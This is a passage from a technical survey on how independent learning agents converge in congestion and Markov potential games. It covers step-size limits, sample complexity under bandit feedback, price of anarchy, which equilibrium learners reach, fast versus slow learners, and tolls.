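Gradient descent on a surface whose curvature is at most β is stable for steps below 2/β. The step-size limit for projected Q-ascent on equal roads follows from this rule with β = N − 1. Convergence theorems use a worst-case bound on the curvature, which can be far higher than the curvature of a particular game.

The table makes the comparison for eight drivers on two equal roads, where the delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it. The third column gives the step size at which the even split loses stability when all drivers share a policy. The last column applies the formulas of Alatur and colleagues.

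| Update | Factor applied to a small imbalance | Actual limit on η | Step size in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Q-ascent | 1 − a | 0.29 | 0.00043 |
| Natural policy gradient | 1 − a/2 | 0.57 | 0.0049 |
| Softmax policy gradient | 1 − a/4 | 1.14 | – |

The theorems' steps are about 660 and 116 times smaller than the limits, so the convergence proofs and the examples of chaos don't contradict each other.

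The step size that Leonardos and colleagues prescribe, (1 − γ)³/(2γNK), needs a small correction. It becomes infinite at γ = 0, which would allow any step in a one-shot game, and the two-road example shows that this is wrong. Adding up the individual bounds in their proof gives a formula with 1 + γ in place of 2γ. At γ = 0.99, this changes the step size by only about 0.5%.

Palaiopanos and colleagues propose a different remedy. They multiply each probability by 1 − εC instead of (1 − ε)ᶜ, where C is the action's expected cost. They prove that in every congestion game, this linear version lowers the expected potential at every update that changes the policies. Each agent can use its own constant ε, as long as 1 − εC stays positive for every possible cost. If the fixed points are isolated and every action starts with positive probability, the agents converge to a Nash equilibrium.

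The condition on ε limits the step size. On two equal roads, it ensures that each update multiplies a small imbalance by a factor between 0 and 1 for any number of drivers, so the drivers never overshoot the even split. But to meet the condition, an agent must know the largest cost it could face, and it would need the same information to choose a safe step size for the exponential version.

### The failed learning rate on the test game

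In the original experiment on the two-state test game, the agents converged at a step size of 0.0001 but not consistently at 0.001. Both are far above the roughly 10⁻⁸ given by the formula of Leonardos and colleagues, which assumes rewards between −1 and 1. With weights of 1 to 4, rewards reach 32 even before the penalty, and adjusting for this would lower the formula's step size to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A step size of 0.0001 also worked with 16 agents and five facilities. The practical limit for this game is therefore tens of thousands of times higher than the formula suggests, but only a few times higher than the step sizes that worked.

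Leonardos and colleagues don't describe the failed runs, so the cause is uncertain. Overshooting is a plausible cause, even though the game rewards crowding. Agents first gather at D because its reward grows with their number. Once more than four are likely to be there, all eight face the penalty, and they may all learn to leave at the same time.

The steps were large enough for the agents to overshoot. If the agents start with equal probabilities and the weights are 1 to 4, the first update with a step size of 0.0001 raises the probability of choosing D in the distancing state by roughly 0.006. With a step size of 0.001, the increase is roughly 0.06, so the agents could go from choosing evenly to all choosing D in little more than a dozen updates.

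The final equilibrium was probably stable. With a penalty above about 4.1, every agent strictly prefers its own facility when four agents are at C and four at D. If all the policies are close to this equilibrium, each exact gradient step increases the probability of the preferred facility, and a larger step only gets the agents there sooner. The failed runs must therefore have failed before reaching the equilibrium, or because of noise in the estimated gradients. Repeating the runs at 0.001 with exact gradients would distinguish between the two explanations.

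## What changes when agents see only their own sampled payoffs?

Agents that know their exact action values provably reach a Nash gap of ε in a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². When they have to estimate those values from the payoffs they receive, most of the proven bounds rise to 1/ε⁵ or 1/ε⁶. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 or a million samples instead of 100 updates. With exact values, a direct policy can also bring back an action whose probability has fallen to zero. Sampling removes this advantage because the agent never observes the payoff of an action it doesn't take.

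### What a driver can see

Suppose a driver's trip has three stages, with a choice of two roads at each, and the roads she picks take 4, 7 and 2 minutes. With full information, she learns the delay on all six roads, including the three she didn't use. With semi-bandit feedback, she learns only the delay on each of the three roads she used. With bandit feedback, she learns only that the trip took 13 minutes. *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Dadi, Panageas and colleagues, 2024) defines all three models.

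In the two-state test game, each agent picks a single facility, so semi-bandit and bandit feedback are the same. But in a game with changing states, no feedback about a single round is enough to determine an action's value. That value includes the action's effect on later rewards, which the agent sees only as play continues.

### Why rare actions give noisy estimates

An agent can estimate the payoff of every action from one sample by importance weighting. It divides the payoff it received by the probability of the action it took, and assigns zero to every other action. An action with payoff r and probability p gets an estimate of r/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so its estimate averages to r.

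The estimates are correct on average, but a single one can be far off. If p = 0.01 and r = 1, the estimate is 100 in one round out of every hundred on average, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 1/p − 1 = 99, so the agent needs about 9,900 samples to reduce the standard error to 0.1. For an action with probability one half, 100 samples are enough.

In the extreme case, a direct policy gives an action probability p = 0. If payoffs are positive, that action then gets an estimate of zero at every update, and the projection keeps its probability at zero. Agents with direct policies therefore use forced exploration. With a small probability ξ, they ignore what they have learned and choose uniformly at random, so each of K actions has a probability of at least ξ/K.

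Exploration lowers the agents' reward, particularly in the test game. Suppose the weights are 1 to 4, the penalty is 20, and the agents have learned to split four at C and four at D. If each agent explores 1% of the time, one of them overcrowds C or D on about 2% of steps and sends everyone to the distancing state. The average reward falls from 14 to about 13.3.

A softmax policy never drops an action completely, but it may still need forced exploration. Estimates of its ordinary gradient are bounded because the gradient contains a factor of p, the action's probability, which cancels the 1/p in the importance weight. That factor also shrinks the signal, however. In the example with two actions worth 1 and 0, where the agent takes the better one with probability 0.01, the standard deviation of a single estimate is about ten times its mean. The ratio is the same for a direct policy, so softmax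 policy gradient avoids very large updates but doesn't learn more from each sample.

Natural policy gradient divides by p again, which brings back the very large updates. If the better action has a probability of 1% and the step size is 0.1, sampling it once multiplies its odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, and raises its probability to 99.6%. An unlucky sample can push a good action's probability close to zero just as quickly. Etesami therefore adds a floor to the probabilities in natural policy gradient, because without one they can become so small that his proof method cannot give a high-probability guarantee.

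### From 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁵

Leonardos and colleagues gave a sampled version of their convergence theorem for Markov potential games. Each agent plays an episode that ends after every step with probability 1 − γ, and estimates its gradient as

ĝᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ · n(s, a) / πᵢ(a | s)

Here Rᵢ is the agent's total reward in the episode and n(s, a) is how often it took action a in state s. The estimate is correct on average, apart from a constant factor close to 1 and an offset that is the same for all actions in a state. The projection cancels this offset. The estimate is very noisy because it credits each action with all of Rᵢ, including rewards that came before the action.

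With forced exploration, after on the order of 1/ε⁶ episodes, at least one of the joint policies reached during training is an ε-Nash policy in expectation. Noisy gradient ascent on a surface like this one typically needs 1/ε⁴ steps. The additional episodes are presumably due to exploration, which has to shrink with ε and so makes the gradient estimates noisier.

Ding and colleagues lowered the number of samples needed to order 1/ε⁵. Their agents keep their policies fixed while they collect a batch of samples, fit their action values by regression, and then take a projected Q-ascent step. A rough calculation gives the same exponent. With n samples and exploration ξ, the estimation error is about 1/√(ξn), and exploration adds an error of about ξ. Setting ξ = n^(−1/3) balances the two errors at about n^(−1/3). Reaching an error of ε then takes about 1/ε³ samples per update, and the method needs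 1/ε² updates, for a total of about 1/ε⁵ samples.

*Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* reaches 1/ε⁵ without batches of this kind. Its Frank-Wolfe method, whose learning curves an earlier section discussed, keeps a running average of gradient estimates:

new average = (1 − ρ) · old average + ρ · latest estimate

Old samples come from policies the agents no longer follow, so reusing them introduces an error. The method keeps this error small by changing the policies slowly. In the version for one-shot games, with eight agents, each agent's policy moves only about 0.02% of the way towards its currently best action at step 10,000. The error in the averaged gradient and the average Nash gap then both shrink like t^(−1/5). The paper extends this rate to Markov potential games. The bound there contains a distribution mismatch coefficient, but the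 agents can run the algorithm without knowing it.

The method also guarantees that an agent's total cost over T steps exceeds that of the best fixed policy by at most order T^(4/5), even if the other agents don't follow the algorithm. Leonardos et al. and Ding et al. bound only the Nash gap.

According to the paper, the regression of Ding and colleagues relies on assumptions about costs that a tabular Markov congestion game can't meet. This objection seems too strong. The regression assumes that action values are linear in some set of features, which is true of any finite game if each state-action pair has its own feature. The bound may get worse with so many features, but it still applies.

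### Learning about roads instead of routes

All of these bounds grow with the number of actions, which is a problem when an action is a route. If the driver's trip had 20 stages instead of three, she would have 40 roads and 1,048,576 routes. Importance weighting on routes would give estimates with a variance of about a million.

Cui, Xiong and colleagues avoid this in *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (2022) by using the fact that delays add up. While the other drivers' policies stay fixed, each road has an expected delay for anyone who joins it, and a route's expected delay is the sum of the expected delays on its roads. With semi-bandit feedback, the driver can estimate each road's expected delay separately. At each stage, half of all routes share any given road, so she collects information about it quickly.

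With bandit feedback, a driver sees only the total delay of each route she takes, but she can compare these totals. Suppose a trip has two stages, with roads a and b at the first and c and d at the second. The delay of route bd equals that of ad plus that of bc minus that of ac, so the delays of three routes determine the fourth. For a trip with 20 such stages, the delays of 21 well-chosen routes determine those of all 1,048,576.

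Cui and colleagues therefore estimate the delay on each road by linear regression on total delays. They explore with a G-optimal design, the distribution over routes that makes the least accurate prediction as accurate as possible. By a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, the variance of that prediction grows with the number of roads, not the number of routes. The agents then make Frank-Wolfe updates, whose step size is limited by the smoothness of the potential. This smoothness depends only on the numbers of agents and roads when it is measured in the norm that suits these updates. It would depend on the number of routes if it were measured in the Euclidean norm that projected methods use.

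For N agents and F facilities, Cui and colleagues give a bound of N¹²F¹²/ε⁶ samples with bandit feedback and N¹²F⁹/ε⁶ with semi-bandit feedback. Both are polynomial, but the powers are so high that they improve on the earlier bound only in enormous games. According to Cui and colleagues, the earlier method of Leonardos and colleagues needs KNF/ε⁶ samples, where K is the number of routes. With two drivers and 20 stages, that bound is about 10¹⁵ times smaller than the new one, and the new one becomes smaller at about 95 stages.

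A central planner who sees every agent's feedback can learn from far fewer samples. Cui and colleagues give an algorithm for such a planner that needs N²F³/ε² samples. Their example is a navigation service that knows every driver's origin and destination and the current delays. At ε = 0.1, the factor in ε is 100 for the planner and a million for the independent drivers, though nobody has shown that independent learning must need this many samples.

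Cui and colleagues' independent method had no guarantee for a single driver whose rivals behave arbitrarily. They left open whether one method could provide that guarantee and also a small Nash gap when all drivers use it. In January 2024, Dadi and colleagues presented an algorithm that does both. A driver's total delay over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed route by at most order T^(4/5), whatever the others do. If all drivers use the algorithm, their average Nash gap falls to ε within order 1/ε⁵ rounds. The algorithm needs only bandit feedback and extends an earlier semi-bandit result by Panageas and co-authors.

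In this method, a driver stores how likely she is to use each road, which takes 40 numbers for the 20-stage trip instead of a million. To drive, she turns these numbers into a random choice among at most 41 routes, plus a small set reserved for exploration called a barycentric spanner. Every other route can be built by adding and subtracting the routes in this set with bounded coefficients. In the two-stage trip, the routes ac, ad and bc form such a set. After each trip, the driver takes a projected gradient step that keeps a minimum weight on the spanner.

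On road networks without cycles, each update takes polynomial time. In general congestion games, an update may take exponential time, even though the number of rounds stays polynomial. The constants are large here too, and the paper gives them inconsistently. The number of facilities is raised to the power 9 in one statement of the result and 13 in others.

### A guarantee for the last policy

The bounds so far concern the average or best joint policy during learning. Michou and colleagues proved in November 2026 that the current joint policy converges in symmetric congestion games with semi-bandit feedback. Its expected Nash gap at round t is at most a constant times t^(−1/3). Ignoring the constant, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 1,000 rounds, the fewest of any result here for agents that learn independently.

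The rate depends on strong assumptions:

- All agents choose from the same set of routes.
- The cost of every facility strictly increases with use.
- Agents see how many others used each facility they picked, as well as its cost. (The costs alone are enough if they know the cost functions.)
- They know the number of agents, and enough about the costs to set the algorithm's parameters.

These assumptions exclude the test game, where crowding raises rewards and the state changes.

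Such a game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which all agents have the same policy, and the potential curves downward from it as the agents' policies diverge. Ordinary gradient steps therefore tend to move away from it. Michou and colleagues add a penalty to each agent's objective, equal to ρ/2 times the total squared distance between the agents' policies and their mean. If ρ is large enough, the potential plus the penalty has a single minimum, at the symmetric equilibrium, and curves upward from it in every direction. The penalty is zero when all agents have the same policy, so it doesn't move the equilibrium.

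An agent can't see the others' policies, but it can estimate their mean from the loads. If a driver finds two other cars on her road, she has a sample of how often the others use it, and importance weighting corrects for how often she takes that road herself. Each agent then takes projected gradient steps that shrink like 1/t, with exploration that shrinks like t^(−1/3). If exploration shrank faster, the estimates would be too noisy, and if it shrank more slowly, the agents would stay away from equilibrium for longer.

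The rate omits a constant that can be huge. For the three drivers and two roads from the first section, with ρ = 4, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 658 × t^(−1/3). This bound takes about 3 × 10¹¹ rounds to reach 0.1, compared with 1,000 if the constant were 1.

The penalty also commits agents to the symmetric equilibrium, even when other equilibria would be better for everyone, as in the three-driver game. And the method can fail against agents who don't use it. Suppose two roads, A and B, each take n minutes when n drivers use them, and one driver always takes A. The other should always take B, which would take her 1 minute. With ρ = 4, the penalty instead pulls her towards imitating the first driver until she takes A 75% of the time, and her trip averages 1.75 minutes. Michou and colleagues suggest that an agent could monitor its own regret and drop the penalty if its regret grows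 too large.

### Learning in changing states without a reset

Etesami's September 2026 paper returns to games with changing states. It covers Markov games that have only an approximate potential, with error α, and agents who see the state, their own action and their own cost. The update is natural policy gradient with a minimum probability ζ/K for each of the agent's K actions:

πᵢ(a | s) ← max{ ζ/K, λ · πᵢ(a | s) · exp(−η · r(s, a) / (1 − γ)) }

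where r(s, a) is the estimated advantage in terms of cost, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To estimate the advantages, an agent multiplies a sampled payoff signal g by 1/πᵢ(a | s) − 1 for the action it took, and by −1 for every other action. It also clips large averages, so that a single lucky sample can't take over the policy.

In the first version, all agents keep their policies fixed until they have visited every state a set number of times. They then average their samples and update together. After T such episodes, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

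average Nash gap ≤ C · T^(−1/4) + A · b^(2/3) + B · α^(1/6) + L(1 + L) / (1 − γ)

where b is the bias in the advantage estimates and L = γδₚ/(1 − γ). Here δₚ is Etesami's measure, described earlier, of one agent's influence on the next state. C, A and B depend on the numbers of agents and actions, on γ and on L. Only the first term shrinks with more learning.

If we ignore the constants and the three fixed terms, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 10⁴ episodes. But the episodes get longer as the target gap gets smaller, because smaller policy updates require more accurate estimates. Counted in single steps of play, the gap shrinks as N^(−1/6) after N steps, so reaching 0.1 takes a million steps.

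In the second version, each agent takes one sample at every step, adds it to a running average for the current state, and immediately updates its policy there. Its information about other states goes out of date in the meantime, since policies keep changing elsewhere. The proof compares the real run with an imaginary one in which all policies are frozen for a short window. If the updates are small, the two runs stay close, so the agents still return to every state often enough for their old information to be useful. The average gap shrinks like T^(−2/15), where T now counts single steps. Reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 10^7.5 steps, or about 32 million, which is roughly 32 times as many as in the version with frozen policies.

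That comparison depends on the fixed errors. The constant C in the first bound grows without limit as α and b both approach zero. For an exact potential game with unbiased estimates, Etesami gives a different tuning with a rate of T^(−1/6) per episode. By the same conversion, that is a billion steps, more than the online version needs. So the two exponents don't establish that freezing policies takes fewer steps.

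#### The price of removing the mismatch coefficient

Earlier bounds can contain a distribution mismatch coefficient, which measures how unevenly policies visit the states and can grow with the number of states. Etesami's two bounds avoid this coefficient by limiting how much one agent can change how often states are visited. The bounds instead include an error that remains however long the agents train, whereas more training can compensate for a large mismatch coefficient.

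If γ = 0.99 and costs lie between 0 and 1, no Nash gap can exceed 100. In the test game δₚ = 1, so L = 99 and the last term of the bound is 990,000. The bound therefore doesn't limit the Nash gap any further in this game. The last term falls below 0.1 only if δₚ is below about 0.00001.

The α term is just as restrictive. With eight agents and four actions each, it falls below 0.1 only if α is below about 10⁻²², even when δₚ is zero. This makes the sharper version described earlier important, because it only adds α to the bound. That version requires agents to estimate the advantages of the potential instead of their own advantages.

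The online version also assumes that, as long as all agents explore, play reaches every state within a fixed number of steps with at least some minimum probability, whatever their policies. In the test game, this probability can be tiny. Suppose all eight agents have learned to choose D in the distancing state and choose each of the other facilities 1% of the time. The game returns to the safe state only if exactly six agents leave D at once and spread evenly across the other facilities, which takes about 400 million steps on average.

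#### Independent facilities and job scheduling

Etesami's main application is the independent-resource congestion games described earlier, in which each facility has its own state. Cui and colleagues introduced this class, but their algorithm for it needs a central planner and regular resets, and it must solve a large game at every update. Etesami's agents learn from only their own costs during continuous play. The rate is again T^(−2/15).

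When each agent has little influence on the facilities' states, the agents need little foresight. An agent that uses its immediate cost as its payoff signal ignores the later consequences of its action, but the resulting bias is at most γδₚ/(1 − γ). The guarantee is therefore strongest where agents can almost treat each state as a separate one-shot game. In the test game, by contrast, agents have to learn that a tempting reward now leads to a penalty at the next step.

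The second application is job scheduling. Job owners choose among machines whose states represent processing conditions or queue lengths, and each owner learns from the delays of its own jobs. The owners need no central scheduler and don't have to compute best responses. The theory suits machines that handle many small jobs, because one job then hardly changes the queue. It is less useful when a single large job can block a machine for hours.

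### Does sampling favour softmax?

The table converts each rate into the number of samples needed to reach a Nash gap of 0.1, ignoring constants and fixed errors. An episode contains many steps, so episode counts and step counts aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Setting | Rate | For a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected policy gradient (Leonardos and colleagues) | Markov potential games, bandit | 1/ε⁶ | 10⁶ episodes |
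| Projected Q-ascent with regression (Ding and colleagues) | Markov potential games, bandit | 1/ε⁵ | 10⁵ episodes |
| Frank-Wolfe with a running average (*Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games*) | Markov potential games, bandit | 1/ε⁵ | 10⁵ episodes |
| Frank-Wolfe with G-optimal design (Cui and colleagues) | One-shot congestion games, bandit | 1/ε⁶ | 10⁶ rounds |
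| Projected gradient with a spanner (Dadi and colleagues) | One-shot congestion games, bandit | 1/ε⁵ | 10⁵ rounds |
| Projected gradient with a consensus penalty (Michou and colleagues) | Symmetric one-shot congestion games, semi-bandit with loads | 1/ε³ | 10³ rounds |
| Natural policy gradient with a floor, frozen policies (Etesami) | Markov α-potential games, bandit | 1/ε⁴ in episodes, 1/ε⁶ in steps | 10⁴ episodes or 10⁶ steps |
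| Natural policy gradient with a floor, fully online (Etesami) | Markov α-potential games, bandit | 1/ε^7.5 in steps | 3 × 10⁷ steps |

None of these results shows that softmax policies need fewer samples than direct ones. The methods with the lowest exponents store probabilities and use Euclidean projections or Frank-Wolfe steps. Etesami's rates are the only ones for natural policy gradient. The online rate is the slowest in the table, but it also covers the hardest conditions, with an approximate potential, no resets and one sample per update.

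Dadi and colleagues come closest to judging between softmax and direct policies. The bandit algorithms with the best regret for a single agent use entropy or other barriers that become infinitely steep at the edge of the simplex. Dadi and colleagues write that such barriers "significantly degrade convergence rates to equilibria", and they chose Euclidean geometry for that reason. This favours direct methods, but they offer it as the motive for a design choice and do not prove that entropy-based methods cannot do better.

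Sampling also makes softmax and direct policies more alike. With exact values, only the softmax bounds contain c, the smallest probability that an agent gives to its currently best actions. Once agents have to explore, a direct policy must also give every action a minimum probability, and its estimates get noisier as that minimum falls. Etesami's floor keeps c from falling below ζ/K. Both kinds of learner then have to keep trying actions that currently look bad, and they need more samples if they try them less often.

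## Do learning agents reach a good equilibrium or crowd into a bad one?

Learning agents can reach an equilibrium and still do badly as a group, for two reasons. In some games every equilibrium is wasteful, so better learning doesn't help. In others a good equilibrium exists, but the agents can settle on a worse one, depending on where they start and how they learn. Tolls can solve the first problem but not always the second.

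### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the first problem in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a wide road, which always takes 1 minute, and a narrow road, which takes x/1,000 minutes when x drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everybody takes it. Each driver then spends 1 minute driving, for a total delay of 1,000 minutes.

With x drivers on the narrow road, the total delay in minutes is x²/1,000 + (1,000 − x). This is lowest at x = 500, where half the drivers take 1 minute and the other half take 30 seconds, for a total of 750 minutes. But no driver on the wide road would stay there, because moving to the narrow road would save her almost half a minute. Her move would also add about half a minute to the combined delay of the drivers already on the narrow road, but none of that added delay falls on her.

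The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For Pigou's roads it is 1,000/750, or 4/3. The only other equilibria have 999 drivers on the narrow road and are almost as bad. Rosenthal's potential is lowest at these equilibria, so learners that minimize it end up with nearly the worst possible total delay.

The example of three friends and two cafés illustrates the second problem. The group does best by meeting in the better café, but meeting in the worse one is also an equilibrium, and it is only half as good.

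### How bad can the worst equilibrium be?

In congestion games with finitely many agents, the price of anarchy is at most 5/2 if every facility's cost is linear, meaning a nonnegative fixed amount plus a nonnegative multiple of the number of users. George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias published this bound in 2005. When there are so many agents that each one's effect is negligible, the bound for linear costs falls to 4/3, which Pigou's road example reaches.

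The proof of the 5/2 bound is short when a facility with n users costs each of them n. Suppose a facility has x users at equilibrium and would have y users in the best outcome. If one of those y agents switched alone to its choice in the best outcome, it would pay at most x + 1 there. No agent gains by such a switch, so the total equilibrium cost is at most the sum of y(x + 1) over all facilities. For whole numbers,

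y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x²

The sum of y² is the lowest possible total cost, and the sum of x² is the equilibrium cost. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most 5/3 of the lowest cost plus 1/3 of itself, which means it is at most 5/2 times the lowest cost.

A game with three agents and six such facilities attains this bound. Each agent chooses either a pair of facilities or a set of three. The pairs don't overlap, so if all agents choose pairs, each has a cost of 2. If all choose triples, two of each agent's facilities have one other user each, so its cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. An agent that switched to its pair would join two users on one facility and one on the other, for a cost of 3 + 2 = 5. No agent gains by switching, so it is an equilibrium for all agents to choose triples, with 2.5 times the lowest cost.

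Learning agents would almost never stay at this equilibrium. If the other two agents choose their triples with probabilities r and s, an agent's triple costs it 2(1 − r) + 2(1 − s) more than its pair. The two options cost the same only if both other agents are certain to choose their triples. Otherwise the pair costs less, and every agent learns to prefer it. Piliouras and colleagues prove that this equilibrium has the highest potential in the game and repels gradient-like learners. In a second standard example, with four agents, they find that the worst equilibrium is a saddle point that learners approach slowly and then leave.

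The worst-case bound can therefore overstate how badly learners do. But some bad equilibria are stable. In the worse café, each friend strictly prefers to stay, so small changes in the others' behaviour don't make anyone leave.

The bound also depends on which cost functions are allowed. Piliouras and colleagues consider a machine that takes 1 second for the first task and 2 seconds for each later one, because it needs time to reset. With n users its cost is 2n − 1, which is positive for every n ≥ 1 but has a negative constant term. If such costs are allowed, the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

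### A guarantee for softmax learners

Chen and colleagues extended this kind of bound to Markov potential games. They invert the price of anarchy, defining it as the agents' total value divided by the best possible total, so 1 is optimal and lower is worse.

Their theorem requires the game to be smooth. Write V(π) for the total value of a joint policy π, and π* for the joint policy with the highest total. Suppose each agent in turn switches alone from π to its part of π*. The game is smooth if, for some constants α and β, the values of the switching agents add up to at least αV(π*) − βV(π). (This α has nothing to do with the error of an approximate potential.) At a Nash policy, no agent gains by switching, so V(π) is at least αV(π*) − βV(π). Rearranging gives

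V(π) ≥ [α / (1 + β)] · V(π*)

This part holds for every Nash policy, whether the agents found it with softmax policies or direct ones.

The second part covers policies during learning, but only under the procedure described earlier, in which the agent with the largest gain moves to an approximate best response and the others keep their policies. Suppose a joint policy falls short of the guarantee above by more than a factor of 1 + σ, where σ is any positive number. Smoothness then implies that some agent can gain at least σ(1 + β)/N times the current total value, where N is the number of agents. The potential rises by as much as the agent gains. Since the potential is bounded, learning can produce only a limited number of policies that fall this far short.

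For example, suppose α = β = σ = 1 and eight agents compute exact best responses. Whenever their joint policy has less than a quarter of the best total value, the next update raises the potential by at least 25%. If the potential starts at 1% of its maximum, this can happen at most 20 times.

The argument requires exact gradients and an exact potential that is always positive and never exceeds the agents' total value. The two-state test game has no exact potential, and a large penalty can make the total value negative, so the argument does not apply to it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds when all agents update at once. Softmax policies matter only for computing the best responses, so a direct method that computed those responses equally well would have the same guarantee.

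The guarantee can also be very weak. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if both choose A, 100 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. When both are at A, an agent that switches alone earns nothing, so smoothness requires α to be at most β/100. The theorem then guarantees less than 1% of the best total value. No bound that covers all equilibria could exceed 1% here, because both agents choosing A is an equilibrium. A stronger guarantee would require knowing how often learners end up at that equilibrium.

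### What decides which equilibrium agents reach?

Which equilibrium the agents reach depends mostly on their starting policies. Suppose two friends earn 1 each if they meet in café A, 2 each if they meet in café B, and nothing if they go to different cafés. Each friend does better by choosing B when the other goes there more than a third of the time. If both start out choosing B more often than that, both learn to choose B, and if both start out choosing it less often, both learn to choose A. If one starts above one third and the other below, the first initially shifts toward A and the second toward B, and the outcome depends on who changes faster.

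The choice of update can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024) compare gradient descent on the probabilities with replicator dynamics. The first corresponds to direct policies and the second to natural policy gradient with softmax policies, both with very small steps. They find a quantity that stays constant along each learning path and use it to locate the boundary between starting policies that lead to one equilibrium and those that lead to the other.

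Suppose the first friend initially chooses B 5% of the time and the second 70%. With direct policies, the first friend moves towards B faster than the second moves towards A, because the first has more to gain. Both end up at B, the better equilibrium. With natural policy gradient and the same starting policies, the first friend's probability of choosing B changes slowly because it is close to zero. The second moves to A before that probability has risen much, and both end up at A, the worse equilibrium.

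But natural policy gradient isn't always worse. Suppose a friend alone at café B gets a payoff of −3, while a friend alone at A still gets 0. B is now the better meeting place but a risky choice, and a friend prefers it only if the other goes there more than two thirds of the time. The table gives the share of starting policies from which the friends reach B, assuming every pair of starting probabilities is equally likely.

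| Payoff from going to B alone | Direct policies | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 73.6% |
| −3 | 22.2% | 26.4% |

Sakos and colleagues prove that this reversal holds generally in symmetric games with two agents, two actions and two competing pure equilibria. When the better equilibrium is also the safer one, meaning the best choice against an opponent who chooses by tossing a fair coin, direct policies reach it more often than natural policy gradient does, and less often otherwise. They also prove that when it is the safer one, the best possible total payoff is at most twice what direct learners get on average over random starts, although the worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad.

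Tests on larger games used 100 random games of each size and 1,000 starting points per game. Two agents had up to 20 actions each and earned something only when their actions matched. With 20 actions, the best possible payoff was on average 1.11 times what direct learners achieved and 1.21 times what replicator learners achieved. In all these games, the equilibria with higher payoffs were also the safer ones, so direct learners had the advantage that the theory predicts.

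Softmax and direct learners can reach different equilibria, although in the café example the payoffs affect the outcome far more than the update rule does. The evidence covers two agents with exact payoffs and infinitely small steps. The comparison leaves out plain softmax policy gradient, which would probably move the boundary further in the same direction because its steps shrink even faster near certainty. The published learning curves for the test game don't show whether the learners reach different equilibria, because they measure only the distance to each run's own final policy.

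Unequal learning rates also shift the boundary. If one of two direct learners updates four times as fast as the other, the slower learner's starting policy counts twice as much. In the example above, if the friend who starts at 70% learns four times as fast as the one who starts at 5%, both end up at A even with direct policies, because the faster learner adapts to the slower one.

Noise can push learners away from an unstable equilibrium, such as the three-agent one with cost 5. It helps much less when both friends have settled on the worse café, A. If each explores at random 1% of the time, each goes to B only 0.5% of the time, far below the one third that would make B attractive to the other.

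### Fast and slow commuters

When crowding hurts, fast learners can benefit at the expense of slow ones. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) simulated 200 commuters travelling to the same destination, half from each of two starting places. The commuters used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each route's value and usually takes the route with the highest estimate. They explored less over time. Each simulation ran for 10,000 steps and was repeated with 40 random seeds.

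The average learning rate was 0.2, and one group learned up to five times as fast as the other (about 0.33 versus 0.07). Michailidis and colleagues measured fairness by the difference in average travel cost between the groups. They also introduced the price of learning, which divides the expected total cost at a given moment by the lowest possible total. Unlike the price of anarchy, it applies even when agents haven't reached an equilibrium.

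The first network was based on Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows everyone down. According to the paper, a free shortcut raises the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400 because all commuters take it. With equal learning rates, the agents ended up between the equilibrium and the best outcome, and neither group had a lasting advantage. With unequal rates, the group that learned faster had shorter travel times throughout, though the price of learning was similar.

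Agents can easily stop short of equilibrium in a network of this kind. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) describes a Braess game in which all three routes take equally long when everyone uses the shortcut. An agent that switches back to one of the other two routes loses no time and shortens everyone else's trip.

However, under the delay formulas that Michailidis and colleagues print for the first network, it isn't an equilibrium for everyone to take the shortcut. If everyone did, one of the two final roads would be empty, and any commuter could save time by using it. The reported totals match the standard Braess network, so either the formulas or the equilibrium must be wrong. Their code is public, so others can check which network they simulated.

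The second network was a simplified, five-station version of the Amsterdam metro. Commuters started in the west or the east and travelled to the central station. The table gives the equilibrium costs for three stages of the network, before any learning.

| Network | Average cost per commuter | Difference between west and east |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 48.5 | 27.0 |
| With the North–South line | 36.7 | 13.8 |
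| With a hypothetical West–Amstel line | 33.2 | 4.5 |

In every stage the equilibrium is also the best outcome, so the price of anarchy is 1, and at equilibrium each new line makes the system faster and fairer. Unequal learning rates can delay or prevent this result. In the first two stages, all groups eventually reached an efficient outcome, but this took thousands of steps when their learning rates were very unequal. After the North–South line opened, commuters from the west had longer trips than at equilibrium whenever those from the east learned faster. With the West–Amstel line, some unequal learning rates also caused lasting inefficiency.

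Fast learners probably have this advantage because they find a new, uncrowded route first. The route is busier by the time slower learners try it, and their falling exploration rate gives them fewer chances to find later improvements. This is the reverse of the café example, where the slower learner's starting policy had more influence.

### Tolls and marginal rewards

A toll can make drivers account for the delay they cause. On Pigou's narrow road, each of x drivers adds 1/1,000 of a minute to every other driver's trip, or (x − 1)/1,000 minutes in total. The toll could charge each driver what that much time is worth to her.

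| Drivers on the narrow road | Delay there | Toll | Delay plus toll | Total delay on both roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.999 | 1,000 |
| 750 | 0.750 | 0.749 | 1.499 | 812.5 |
| 500 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.999 | 750 |
| 250 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.499 | 812.5 |

The wide road still takes 1 minute. With 500 drivers on the narrow road, nobody there wants to leave, and a driver who joined them would face a delay plus toll of 1.001 minutes. The only equilibrium is now the best outcome. Whenever a driver changes roads, the change in her delay plus toll equals the change in total delay. Total delay is therefore now the potential function, so learners that lower the potential reduce congestion.

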